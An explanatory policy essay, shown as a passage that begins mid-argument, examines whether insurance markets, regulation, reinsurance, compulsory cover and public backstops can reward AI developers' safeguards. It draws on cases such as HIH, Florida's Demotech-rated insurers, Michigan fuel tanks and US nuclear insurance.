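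In principle, a rule like this also rewards safeguards. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers for $100 million each, and their failures are independent. Without safeguards, the insurer needs enough capital to cover three failures in a year to be 99.5% confident of paying its claims. With safeguards, it needs enough to cover only one, so its capital requirement falls from $300 million to $100 million (ignoring premiums). If holding capital costs 8% a year, the safeguards save $1.6 million per developer, on top of $3 million in claims. With $20 million policies, they save only $0.32 million in capital costs and $0.6 million in claims per developer, which together are less than the $1.3 million that the safeguards and audit cost.

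The insurer gets this reward only if its capital requirement depends on its customers' safeguards, but standard formulas are much cruder. The American and standard European formulas both base much of the charge for new policies on premiums. If an insurer cuts its price by 25% for the same risk, that part of its requirement also falls by 25%, even though it now needs more capital.

New risks are also slow to enter the formulas. Under the draft principles in NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble*, regulators should add an emerging risk by the time it becomes material to the industry or a recognisable part of it. Affirmative AI cover is probably still too small to count as material. Solvency II applies to all "quantifiable risks", but the chance of a severe AI failure is hard to quantify. Even a perfect calculation could leave out the worst disasters. If a single policy had a 0.4% chance of a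 $100 million loss, the insurer could meet the 99.5% target on that policy without holding any capital for that loss.

A sound insurer can't easily use its capital to win customers either. According to the same NAIC draft, regulators keep each company's calculation confidential, and the model laws bar insurers from using the results to compare themselves with competitors. The regulators' reason is that the formula identifies weak companies and does not rank strong ones. The restrictions leave customers to judge an insurer's strength by other means.

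### The collapse of HIH

Capital rules also depend on an insurer's own estimate of its future claims, which an underpricing insurer is likely to get wrong. HIH, the Australian insurer that kept its prices low because it needed the cash, collapsed in March 2001 with a shortfall of up to 5.3 billion Australian dollars.

Under the Australian rules of the time, an insurer's minimum capital was mainly a percentage of its premiums or of its claims reserves, whichever was greater. HIH's low prices reduced the first figure for each policy, and its low reserves reduced the second and also overstated its net assets. A royal commission under the judge Neville Owen reported in 2003 that HIH failed mainly because it had not set aside enough for claims. HIH had also bought reinsurance that improved its accounts but passed on little risk.

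The regulator, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, was less than three years old when HIH failed. The commission found that the regulator had missed many warning signs and acted too slowly, but it did not find that the regulator had caused the collapse. By the time the figures clearly showed a problem, HIH had probably been insolvent for a while, and closing it earlier would mainly have stopped it from selling more underpriced policies. That would still have helped its competitors, which had been losing customers to HIH's low prices.

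Australia introduced risk-based capital requirements the following year. These would have made it harder for HIH to hide its position, but a regulator would still have needed to challenge the insurer's estimates. With AI insurance, the regulator might have no better estimates than the insurer.

### Who pays when an insurer fails?

Australia had no general fund to pay HIH's customers, so the federal government set up a scheme to pay some of them. Every American state has an insurance guaranty fund for this purpose. *Insurance Guaranty Funds* (Abramson, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fund pays a failed insurer's claims up to a cap, typically around $300,000 per claimant. It recovers what it can from the failed company and charges the rest to the surviving insurers in the state, in proportion to their market share.

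Customers protected by a guaranty fund have less reason to avoid a weak insurer that charges less. Surviving insurers pay into the fund at the same rate whether they are strict or lax. A strict insurer can therefore lose customers to an underpricing rival and then help pay that rival's claims after it fails. Abramson and colleagues cite earlier research in which guaranty funds encouraged insurers to take more risk.

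Their own study of home insurance also found that when an insurer got into trouble, healthy insurers sold less cover in the states where it had operated than in other states, partly to reduce the charges they would owe if it failed. The reduction was more than twice as large where insurers could not deduct these charges from their state taxes. New York, where the charges do not depend on a particular failure, had no significant reduction. So an underpricing insurer may drive away sound competitors even after it fails.

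These funds probably matter little to the developer with a $100 million policy, since $300,000 would hardly reduce its loss. They matter more to the refund company, whose $4 million claim might consist of many smaller claims by individual shops. If the buyer of a large AI policy does not care whether its insurer is sound, the more likely reason is that the buyer is judgment-proof.

### The market for new risks

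Much AI insurance may fall outside guaranty funds because new products usually start in the surplus lines market, where insurers cover risks that ordinary licensed insurers turn down. NAIC's *Surplus Lines* explains that such products lack the claims history that normal pricing methods need, and may move to licensed insurers once enough data exist. In *Market Need for Specialized Expertise Propels US Surplus Lines Market* (2025), AM Best expects AI liability to follow this route. Surplus lines insurers already write almost two-thirds of American cyber insurance by premium, according to Mixides's *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market* (2026).

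| Rule | Licensed insurer | American surplus lines insurer | Foreign surplus lines insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | State rules | Its home state's rules | Its home country's rules, and NAIC's criteria if listed |
| Regulation of prices and wording | Usually | Almost none | Almost none |
| Guaranty fund | Yes, up to a cap | Generally no | Generally no |

A surplus lines insurer does not need approval for the price of its AI cover, though its home regulator can still act if its capital runs low. Its customers have more reason to check that it can pay claims, because no guaranty fund protects them.

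This arrangement has worked well for the past 20 years. AM Best counts only one surplus lines insurer that got into serious financial trouble between the end of 2003 and mid-2025, and credits insurers' discipline in soft markets for this record. But it counts 24 from 1998 to 2003, as a long soft market ended. In 2001, 3% of surplus lines insurers got into such trouble, twice the rate for licensed insurers. AM Best warns that confidential action by regulators may hide some recent cases. An educational foundation linked to the surplus lines industry commissions AM Best's annual report.

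Earlier failures were worse for customers. Insurance Journal's *Surplus Lines* (2012) reports that several insolvencies in the 1970s and 1980s, some involving fraud, left millions of dollars of claims unpaid.

### A lenient rating agency in Florida

Most customers can't analyse an insurer's accounts, so they rely on financial strength ratings. A rating agency studies the insurer's capital, reserves, reinsurance and business, and publishes a grade for its ability to pay claims. Brokers and clients often insist on a minimum grade. An insurer that underprices should eventually fall below that minimum and lose customers.

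However, the insurer pays for the rating and can choose the agency. *When Insurers Exit* (Sastry, Sen and Tenekedjieva, 2024) studies Florida, where traditional home insurers were leaving the areas most exposed to hurricanes. Smaller insurers rated by a newer agency, Demotech, took their place, growing from almost none of the market in the 1990s to more than half by 2018.

The researchers combined insurers' county-level sales from 2009 to 2018 with the insurers' accounts, ratings and regulatory examinations, and with mortgage records. They counted any insurer that Demotech had ever rated as a Demotech insurer, even if another agency had also rated it.

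| Average insurer | Demotech | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $300 million | More than $3 billion |
| States in which it operates | 3 | 27 |
| Share of premiums from home insurance | 70% | 25% |
| Share of premiums passed to reinsurers | Close to 50% | Less than 15% |
| Share of insurers that failed in Florida, 2009 to 2022 | 19% | None |

Insurers rated by Demotech had an average risk-based capital ratio 57% lower than that of traditional insurers, but still above the level at which regulators intervene, so the capital rules did not keep these insurers out of the market. Regulators also did not examine them significantly more often than safer companies.

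Almost every Demotech rating was an A or better. The researchers built a model that predicts AM Best's ratings from an insurer's accounts, to estimate how that stricter agency might have rated the same insurers. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, accept a mortgage only if the home's insurer meets a minimum rating. The researchers estimated that 67% of the Demotech insurers would have missed Freddie Mac's minimum if AM Best had rated them, and 21% would have missed Fannie Mae's.

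Magnolia, for example, entered Florida in April 2008 with an A rating from Demotech and took over more than 100,000 policies from the state's own insurer within the year. Its rating under the model would have been B-minus. Magnolia had expected claims to take 25% of premiums and reinsurance 38%, but they took 47% and 55%. Regulators liquidated it in April 2010.

Demotech's president, Joseph Petrelli, called the study a "hit job" in an interview reported by Claims Journal. Petrelli blamed the failures on a surge of lawsuits and fraud that he said nobody could have predicted, and argued that an agency that rates most of a market will rate most of its failures. But market share doesn't explain why 19% of the insurers the study counted as Demotech's failed and none of those it counted as AM Best's did. That comparison is slightly unfair to Demotech, because one of the seven insurers that failed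 in 2021 and 2022 also had an A-minus from AM Best, and the study counts it only as a Demotech insurer. Petrelli's objection to the predicted ratings is stronger, since the model explains only about 60% of the variation in AM Best's real ones.

It is also uncertain how much business the new insurers won by underpricing. Adjusted for risk, they charged about $38 less a year per $100,000 of cover, or $133 less for a $350,000 home. Sastry and colleagues see signs that low prices attracted customers, but also that traditional insurers were leaving anyway. They think that, either way, the new insurers could not have grown so much if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had refused to accept their ratings.

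The losses fell on homeowners, who waited years for payment, and on surviving insurers, which had to contribute to the guaranty fund. Mortgage defaults also rose. After Hurricane Irma in 2017, they rose about 70% above their usual rate among loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy. They did not rise among larger loans, whose borrowers more often had traditional insurers. The researchers attribute about 16% of the two companies' expected losses in Florida to weak insurers, a cost that could reach taxpayers. A Freddie Mac spokesperson told Claims Journal that serious delinquencies in its national portfolio were near a 20-year low, but that does not rule out a problem in Florida.

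Lenders apparently knew which insurers were weak. In areas with fragile insurers, they rejected more applications for large loans, which they would have to keep, but were no stricter about loans they could sell. A client that asks an AI developer to hold a policy from any A-rated insurer could, like Fannie Mae, accept a weak insurer because of its rating, and the developer, like the lenders, would have little reason to correct the mistake.

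Rating agencies can also come under political pressure. In 2022 Demotech warned some Florida insurers that it might downgrade them. State officials feared that millions of homeowners would lose acceptable insurance, and they attacked the agency, with one calling it "rogue". Demotech downgraded only four insurers. According to Columbia Business School, Florida then "essentially backed" about 20 risky insurers. Downgrading an AI insurer would worry fewer voters, but an agency might still hesitate if a few insurers covered most of the market.

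Sen told the Senate Budget Committee that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac should use their purchasing power to charge lenders more for mortgages backed by fragile insurers, and that capital rules should take more account of climate risk.

### What a reinsurer can demand

Reinsurers have money at stake, unlike rating agencies, and they know more about insurance than most customers. Suppose the insurer with $10 million of capital reinsures 90% of the developer's risk and charges only $3 million for the $100 million policy.

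Under a proportional contract, the reinsurer receives 90% of the premium and pays 90% of any claim. It usually returns part of its premium as a commission to cover the insurer's costs. Even without a commission, it would receive $2.7 million and expect to pay $3.6 million. A reinsurer that knew the odds would therefore refuse, insist on a higher price or ask for safeguards. The safeguards would save the reinsurer $2.7 million a year in expected claims and the insurer $0.3 million, so the reinsurer has nine times as much financial reason to demand them.

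Under an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays the part of a loss above a threshold, here $10 million. Before expenses, it would charge the insurer $3.6 million without safeguards and $0.9 million with them, regardless of what the developer pays. The insurer has to recover that charge, so without safeguards it needs $4 million, including $0.4 million for the claims it keeps. The thinly capitalised insurer can no longer make money at $0.42 million, because a reinsurer with enough capital is now pricing the rest of the risk.

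This works only if the reinsurer charges more to cover careless developers than careful ones. At any flat reinsurance price, the lax insurer's offer would be $1 million cheaper than the strict one's. If the reinsurer charged $2 million for every developer, for example, the lax offer would cost $2.4 million and the strict offer $3.4 million. Pricing by risk matters more than even a large discount. If reinsurers halved their prices but still charged according to risk, the strict offer would remain cheaper, at $1.85 million compared with $2.2 million for the lax one.

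Flat pricing is a danger because a reinsurance contract usually covers an insurer's whole portfolio. The reinsurer may study the insurer's methods and a sample of its customers, but it rarely examines each customer's safeguards. It has more influence over policy wording, because if it excludes AI failures, the insurer must either exclude them too or bear the losses alone.

Cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, so a few large reinsurers could affect the terms of many policies. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers encourage insurers to recognise particular AI safety standards, perhaps as a minimum requirement for cover. They also suggest that reinsurers ask for structured technical reports before insurers settle major claims. Lawyers have discouraged written reports after cyberattacks, but this requirement could counter their advice because an insurer would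 have trouble recovering money from its reinsurer without a report.

But past evidence on reinsurers is discouraging. Harrington and Danzon found signs of recklessness among insurers that relied heavily on reinsurance in the early 1980s. The insurers that Demotech rated in Florida bought far more reinsurance than their competitors, but 19% of them still failed. Sastry and colleagues note that fewer of these insurers' reinsurers had good ratings, and that reinsurance prices rise sharply after a disaster. An insurer may therefore learn the true cost of the risk only after it has sold a year of cheap policies.

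### Central control at Lloyd's

Lloyd's of London offers a better test of whether oversight can stop competing insurers from undercutting each other. It is a marketplace of separate insurance syndicates. Its central body approves each syndicate's yearly business plan and sets how much capital the syndicate must hold. A shared fund pays claims if a member cannot, so the members all have an interest in restraining reckless ones.

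After Lloyd's lost £2 billion in 2017, its central body told syndicates to review the worst-performing 10% of their business and their other loss-making lines. They had to show how they would make these profitable or stop selling them. Some stopped selling whole kinds of insurance. Claims and expenses fell from 114% of premiums in 2017 to 102% in 2019 and 93.5% in 2021. AM Best thinks this work improved the quality of the market's business and that Lloyd's oversight remains robust.

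Prices were rising in many insurance markets over the same period, so the review doesn't explain all of the improvement. But it showed that a central body can make insurers give up business that each might otherwise have kept for fear of losing it to a competitor. The review could not stop the customers they dropped from going to insurers outside Lloyd's. It also didn't require anyone to become safer, since a syndicate could restore its profits by charging more.

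Lloyd's then used its power over policy wording to require that, from March 31, 2023, new and renewed standalone cyber policies exclude losses from state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's security or ability to function. Without the rule, a syndicate might have won customers by leaving out the exclusion, while exposing the shared fund to an enormous loss. The rule stopped syndicates from competing this way, but insurers outside Lloyd's still could.

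The exclusion protects Lloyd's against a loss that could hit thousands of customers at once, but it doesn't make a hospital's computers harder to attack. As with other exclusions, insurers now have less to gain from preparing their customers for this kind of attack, while customers have more to gain from preparing for it.

Trout and colleagues suggest that Lloyd's or Britain's insurance regulator should set a date for ending silent AI cover, and that Lloyd's should track how much AI risk its members have taken on. Once silent cover ended, insurers that charge for AI cover would no longer compete with policies that include it for free. Lloyd's could go further and make syndicates test AI systems before insuring them, but so far it has controlled losses and policy wording, not customers' safety.

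### Why the restraints weaken in a soft market

Reinsurers compete with each other too. When capital is plentiful, an insurer that dislikes one reinsurer's conditions can look for another, just as a developer can shop around for a lax insurer. The reinsurer that offers the lowest price may have underestimated the risk, so the winner's curse can affect reinsurers as well as the insurers they are meant to correct.

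Capital has been plentiful recently. AM Best reports strong inflows into American surplus lines, many of them from private equity. The number of specialist surplus lines insurers grew from 148 in 2018 to 202 in 2024. Insurance Journal (2026) attributes slower growth in surplus lines premiums during 2025 partly to competition in lines such as cyber insurance, which contains much of the silent AI cover. The European Commission expects its revision of Solvency II to leave insurers with more capital above their requirements. Ashurst's *Solvency II Delegated Regulation* gives January 30, 2027 as the expected starting date. Insurers might invest the extra capital elsewhere or use it to sell more cover.

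Some of the new companies are fronting insurers, which issue policies but pass most of the risk to reinsurers for a fee. AM Best's *Surplus Lines Market Premium Moderates Through First Nine Months of 2025* (2026) says that some of them are explicitly trying to gain market share. Suppose a fronting insurer issues the developer's policy for $3 million, keeps 5% of the risk and earns a fee of 5% on the premium it passes on. It expects to lose $50,000 on its share of the risk and earn about $140,000 in fees, so it gains about $90,000 from a policy that is underpriced by $1 million.

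The fronting insurer must pay the whole claim if its reinsurer can't, so it has good reason to check the reinsurer's finances. It has much less reason to check the developer's safeguards. A managing general agent often chooses the customers, and it may also work for commission. Agents and other managers with this authority produced 23.5% of the 2024 surplus lines premiums that AM Best surveyed, up from 19.7% for 2023. If the agent, the fronting insurer and the reinsurer each rely on one of the others to examine the customer, the customer may go unexamined.

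Insurers can also respond to stricter rules by moving business to where the rules don't apply. *The Regulatory Paradox of Climate Insurance* (2026) describes home insurers that responded to growing climate losses by shifting towards surplus lines and reorganising as smaller companies with little spare capital. These changes reduced each insurer's own exposure but left households more vulnerable. A large insurer could similarly put its AI policies into a small subsidiary, so that a catastrophe would bankrupt the subsidiary but spare the rest of the group.

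Even if all these controls worked, they would correct only part of the problem. The lax insurer could have ample capital, an excellent rating and a sound reinsurer that charged the right price, and its $20 million policy would still cost the developer less than the strict offer. A regulator would consider an insurer that excluded AI altogether even safer, because the regulator's job is to make sure that insurers can pay the claims they have agreed to cover, however limited that cover is.

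## Does compulsory insurance protect safety standards?

A law could make the developer buy a larger policy than it would choose. Compulsory insurance is common. Massachusetts began requiring drivers to carry liability insurance in 1927, according to CSIS, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed. But customers who have to buy insurance they don't want will look for the cheapest policy that satisfies the law, so the effect on safety standards depends heavily on which policies the law accepts.

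### What the law can specify

The simplest law only requires developers to have some liability insurance. This stops judgment-proof developers from going uninsured. It also stops developers from dropping their cover once an insurer's advice has made them safer, a possibility that Trout thinks discourages insurers from giving such advice. But developers can still take the advice and move to a cheaper insurer.

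In the 2024 paper on catastrophic losses, Trout argues that compulsory insurance eliminates adverse selection. Compulsory insurance does keep careful developers from leaving the market altogether, but they can still switch insurers, so a lax insurer that charges everyone the same price could lose its safest customers.

The law can also set a minimum limit, forbid certain exclusions and decide which insurers qualify. The table adds these requirements one at a time for the developer whose system could cause $100 million of harm, assuming the developer has no other assets and buys the cheapest policy allowed.

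| What the law requires | Cheapest way to comply | Yearly cost | Safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some liability insurance | A lax policy with a $1 million limit | $40,000 | No |
| A limit of $100 million | A policy that excludes this kind of failure | Almost nothing for this risk | No |
| The same limit, with this failure covered | A policy from an insurer with only $10 million of capital | $0.42 million | No |
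| The same cover, from an insurer that can pay | The strict insurer's policy | $2.3 million | Yes |

The minimum limit makes the premium reflect more of the potential harm, the ban on exclusions stops the policy from leaving that harm out, and the rule about insurers stops the developer from buying cover from a company that couldn't pay the claims. Leaving out any one of these requirements could make the others nearly useless.

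Even under the strictest law in the table, a well-funded insurer could underestimate the risk and so undercut the strict insurer. Insurers would also still have little reason to pay for research that their rivals can copy.

If the law required every developer to use certain safeguards, no insurer could win customers by waiving them, which would deal with the first of these problems. But lawmakers would have to know which safeguards to require, and someone would have to check that developers used them. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) analyse underground fuel tanks and argue that insurance can succeed where fines and orders to manage risks better both fail, because small firms can escape fines by going bankrupt and firms ignore the orders.

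### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Underground tanks at gas stations can rust and leak fuel into drinking water. In 1988 the American government began requiring tank owners to prove they could pay for a leak. Most needed at least $1 million of cover per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, studied three neighbouring states, Michigan, Illinois and Indiana, which all set up funds in 1988 or 1989. Owners typically paid a fund about $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's age or condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its tax and kept its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995.

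Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. In 1997, three insurers quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a station with three new fibreglass tanks. For a station with three bare steel tanks from 1975, one insurer refused to quote and the other two quoted $3,800 and $5,610. Under another set of prices, from 2004, the insurance savings alone justified buying a double-walled tank, since they were worth more than $5,300 over 30 years and the tank cost at most $3,000 extra.

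The researchers used state records of about 236,000 tanks to compare leaks before and after Michigan's change.

| State | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990 to 1994 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996 to 2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (switched to private insurance) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (kept its fund) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (kept its fund) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. This assumes that leaks per 100 sites would otherwise have fallen by the same amount in Michigan as in Illinois. Because Michigan started with a higher rate, it may be fairer to assume the same percentage fall. The switch would then have prevented about 2,000 leaks, which is still a large effect.

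About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open throughout, where owners got rid of old tanks faster than owners in the other states. The other half came from sites that eventually closed. Michigan did not close a larger share of its sites than Illinois, but the ones it closed had been more likely to leak.

The study has some limits. Michigan was the only one of the three states that switched, and the margins of error account for badly recorded leaks but not for other changes there at the same time. The researchers had no direct records of maintenance or of most new equipment. Owners with private insurance might also have chosen not to report leaks to keep their premiums down, but the researchers think this unlikely because inspectors would probably have found the leaks and the fine for not reporting one was $11,000 a day. The researchers wanted others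 to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their own funds.

Owners in all three states had to have cover, so the study shows the effect of pricing by risk, not the effect of compulsory insurance itself. It also suggests that public safety standards mattered a great deal, since leaks fell by almost half in Illinois and Indiana without private insurance. Federal rules required existing tanks to have leak detection by the end of 1993 and corrosion protection by the end of 1998, and well over half of the sites in each state closed. Together, these changes probably prevented more leaks than risk-based premiums did.

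Insurers helped enforce the federal standard by often refusing to cover tanks that didn't meet it, even before the deadline. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told the researchers anecdotes about state funds that did not use their power to withhold money from owners who broke the rules. The funds' administrators wanted the pollution cleaned up, and owners and legislators saw the payments as an entitlement.

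The state funds also show how a weak insurer can undermine compulsory cover. The federal rule allowed them as an alternative to private insurance, but by 2007 eight of them were insolvent, with $2 billion of unpaid liabilities. In Florida, mortgage companies similarly required homeowners to have an insurer with a good rating, but accepted ratings from a lenient agency. In both cases the customer had the required proof of insurance, but whoever required it had not made sure that the fund or insurer had enough money to pay claims.

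Private insurers in Michigan charged for risk even though they competed with each other. An owner whom one insurer refused could go to another, but still paid more than four times as much as the owner of a new system. Tanks are an easy case, however, because an insurer can find out a tank's age and material from a form, leaks are common enough to learn from, and the average cleanup cost of $125,000 was far below the required limit. Insurance for an AI agent that issues refunds might come to resemble insurance for tanks, but insurance for an AI system that could cause a catastrophe would not.

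### How nuclear insurance works

American nuclear power is the usual model for insuring AI catastrophes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear plant owners to have cover for harm to the public and, in return, caps their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) describes several layers of this cover.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
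|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million per site |
| Payments after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

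The owners pay into the $15 billion layer only if an accident costs more than $500 million. They then share the excess equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025). If an accident caused $5 billion of harm to the public, the insurance pool would pay the first $500 million and the owners would owe about $47 million per reactor.

The owner of the reactor that failed would owe no more than the owner of the safest reactor in the country. This layer therefore gives owners only a weak reason to make their own plants safer, although an owner whose reactor failed would also lose the plant. It does give every owner a reason to care about safety at other owners' plants. The private layer can reward a safe plant more directly, because American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds.

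The scheme paid claims from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers had $140 million available and paid about $71 million, including living expenses for families who had left their homes. No American accident has led to claims on the scale of the $15 billion layer, but a worse accident could exhaust it.

The American nuclear insurance scheme meets nearly every condition for protecting safety standards. Plant owners must have large cover, and ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so there is little silent cover to compete with it. A federal regulator also licenses the plants. But only one private pool sells the liability cover, so owners can't switch to a laxer insurer. The scheme therefore isn't evidence that compulsory insurance protects standards when insurers compete, and we can't tell from it how much of the industry's safety comes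 from insurance and how much from the regulator.

### Two laws for AI

Trout compares two ways of making AI companies insure.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many AI developers and companies that use their systems | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
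| Exclusions | Allowed | Not for dangers such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
| Insurers | Any, including captives | Only highly rated ones, and no captives |

Trout expects several surplus lines insurers to compete for customers under the broad law. Uncertainty would push premiums up, while the desire for market share and claims data would push them down. Most insurers would wait for losses instead of studying the risk in advance, and they would exclude catastrophes if they could. Trout thinks that without a minimum rating, insurers could keep undercutting each other on price. He doubts the effect would be large, because weak insurers might avoid such an unfamiliar market.

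A limit of $100 million is high enough for some companies. It is well above the level at which the strict insurer could win the developer's business in the earlier example, and far more than the refund company needs. For companies like these, lawmakers could fix most of the broad law's faults by restricting exclusions and weak insurers, without raising the limit.

For catastrophes, however, the insurance limit can determine whether a safeguard is worth paying for. Suppose a safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. That reduction is worth $50 million a year to society. If the developer can pay claims only from its insurance, the safeguard reduces expected claims by $0.5 million a year at a limit of $100 million and by $10 million a year at a limit of $2 billion. The safeguard would therefore be worth paying for under the narrow law, with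 its $2 billion limit, but not under the broad law.

Even $2 billion would be a small part of some losses. Trout puts the global cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion. Some worthwhile safeguards would therefore still cost more than they saved in claims.

Trout's 2024 paper also proposes making the developer alone liable for catastrophes, whether or not it was careless, up to a cap set by law. Trout argues that a cap does little harm if it is far above what the developer could pay, and that a cap much above $200 billion would probably not make the developer any more careful. However, making only the developer liable would give companies that use its models less reason to be careful.

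### Would anyone sell the cover?

Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few of them might cover AI catastrophes up to a limit of a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million. By comparison, the average premium for a nuclear site with one reactor is about $1.1 million, or 0.22% of its $500 million limit.

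The largest developers could probably afford the insurance. At a 10% premium, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which is less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. The main obstacle is that insurers don't want to risk $2 billion at any price they now discuss. If the law banned developers from operating without the policy, it would therefore effectively ban the development of advanced AI. Some people might welcome such a ban, though Trout does not, and a legislature should impose one only if it intends to.

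The nuclear law avoids this problem. According to OpenJurist's copy of the text, it refers to private cover equal to the most that private insurers will sell, so regulators could raise the amount as the market grew. It rose from $450 million to $500 million at the start of 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. An AI law could do the same. But with a limit of $500 million, the safeguard in the example would save only $2.5 million a year in claims, half of what it costs.

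Trout proposes creating a single specialised insurer, so that developers could not turn to a laxer one. The government would encourage developers to form a mutual. If they refused, it could make insurance companies sell the cover through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price.

A mutual would still need enough money to pay claims. If five developers each paid it $160 million a year for $2 billion of cover, it would collect $800 million in its first year, and a single full loss would leave it $1.2 billion short. The other four developers could promise to cover the shortfall after a loss, as reactor owners do, at a cost of $300 million each. That seems affordable for the richest developers. But a layer as large as the nuclear industry's $15 billion would cost five developers $3 billion each, compared with $158 million per reactor. A disaster that turned the public or investors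 against AI could also leave some developers unable to pay their share.

Under Trout's rules, a new mutual would also need a high rating. It could get some of the money from catastrophe bonds, which Trout and colleagues also suggest. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Like insurers, they would have difficulty working out the odds.

Trout is fairly optimistic about insurers' ability to price risk. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was roughly right. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. In the longer article, though, Trout finds that insurers have done badly with dangers nobody had thought of, such as the attacks of September 11, 2001 and long pandemic lockdowns. A law that names specific catastrophes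 would make insurers study those, but it might do nothing about a kind of AI disaster missing from the list.

### Should developers be allowed to insure themselves?

Trout expects that if a law let developers insure through captives (insurers they own), the richest would do so, while smaller rivals would pay very high premiums or find no cover.

A captive does not necessarily make its owner careless. If Alphabet's captive paid a $2 billion claim, Alphabet's shareholders would bear the loss, much as they would without insurance. In the simple examples used so far, a company that can pay in full already has the right incentive. Trout objects that a captive adds nothing to that incentive. It wouldn't correct managers who are too optimistic, slow down a race for market share or pay for research that helps the whole industry. The case for banning captives therefore depends on how strong the evidence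 is that rich developers make these mistakes.

Such a ban would be stricter than the precedents. The nuclear law lists self-insurance among the ways to provide the first layer of protection, and the fuel tank rules let large companies insure themselves if they passed strict financial tests.

A ban might also be easy to avoid. A highly rated fronting insurer could issue the policy and pass nearly all the risk to the developer's captive through reinsurance. The law would have to limit how much risk could return to the developer this way.

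### Bills to license verifiers

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. But the American bills and laws that CSIS describes deal with checking AI systems, not insuring them. Several would license independent verification organisations, private bodies that test AI systems against a safety standard.

| Measure | Status by about August 2026 | Main provision |
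|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-100 | Signed in June | A voluntary trial from July 2027 with up to five licensed verifiers |
| Ohio's House Bill 628 | In committee | Courts would presume that a developer is not liable for harms of a kind that a verifier had checked |
| California's Senate Bill 813 | Under consideration | Certified AI systems would get protection from liability |
| Great American AI Act | Draft for discussion in Congress | Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and repeat the checks every six months |
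| Laws in Illinois and New York | Passed | Developers of the most advanced models must have outside audits, but the states do not license the auditors |

The draft in Congress comes closest to a safety standard that applies whichever insurer a developer uses. It covers companies that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In Connecticut, by contrast, a developer could decline to take part in the checks.

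Protection from liability could improve or reduce safety, depending on how strict the verifier is. If the developer in the earlier example had to use real safeguards to get this protection, it would work like a negligence rule and let the strict insurer win the developer's business at a somewhat lower limit. If a lenient verifier approved the developer without those safeguards, the chance of failure would stay at 4%, but the developer and its insurer would rarely have to pay. Both would then have less reason to prevent accidents than if the law had never been passed.

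Gabriel Weil, who supports compulsory insurance, objects that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the states would license verifiers and forbid their staff to own shares in the companies they check. It adds that an insurer relying on a verifier would still have its own money at risk. These rules should help, but even with five licensed verifiers in Connecticut, a developer could look for the most lenient one. Having the insurer's money at risk is also a weaker safeguard if the verifier's approval makes claims unlikely to succeed. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of these verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper.

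### A public backstop

If insurers won't cover the largest losses, the government could promise to pay for them. CSIS proposes a version of the nuclear scheme and cites figures from Trout and colleagues. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the federal government would pay only after that.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare this backstop but introduce it in stages. The government would first collect data on AI incidents and find out which losses insurers won't cover. This would reduce the risk of subsidising insurance that companies could have bought anyway. But a disaster might happen before the government has enough data. After the September 11 attacks, insurers lost $32.5 billion and many stopped covering terrorism, which delayed large construction projects until the government intervened.

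The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted. CSIS answers that if they are right, the government backstop would never have to pay and would cost nothing. That is true of the government's payments, but the promise of a backstop can change behaviour even if it never pays out.

Suppose that a $100 billion AI disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and that private insurance and the industry fund would pay the first $20.5 billion and the government would pay the rest. The government's expected cost would be about $80 million a year. If it charged developers nothing for this cover, they would receive a subsidy of that size.

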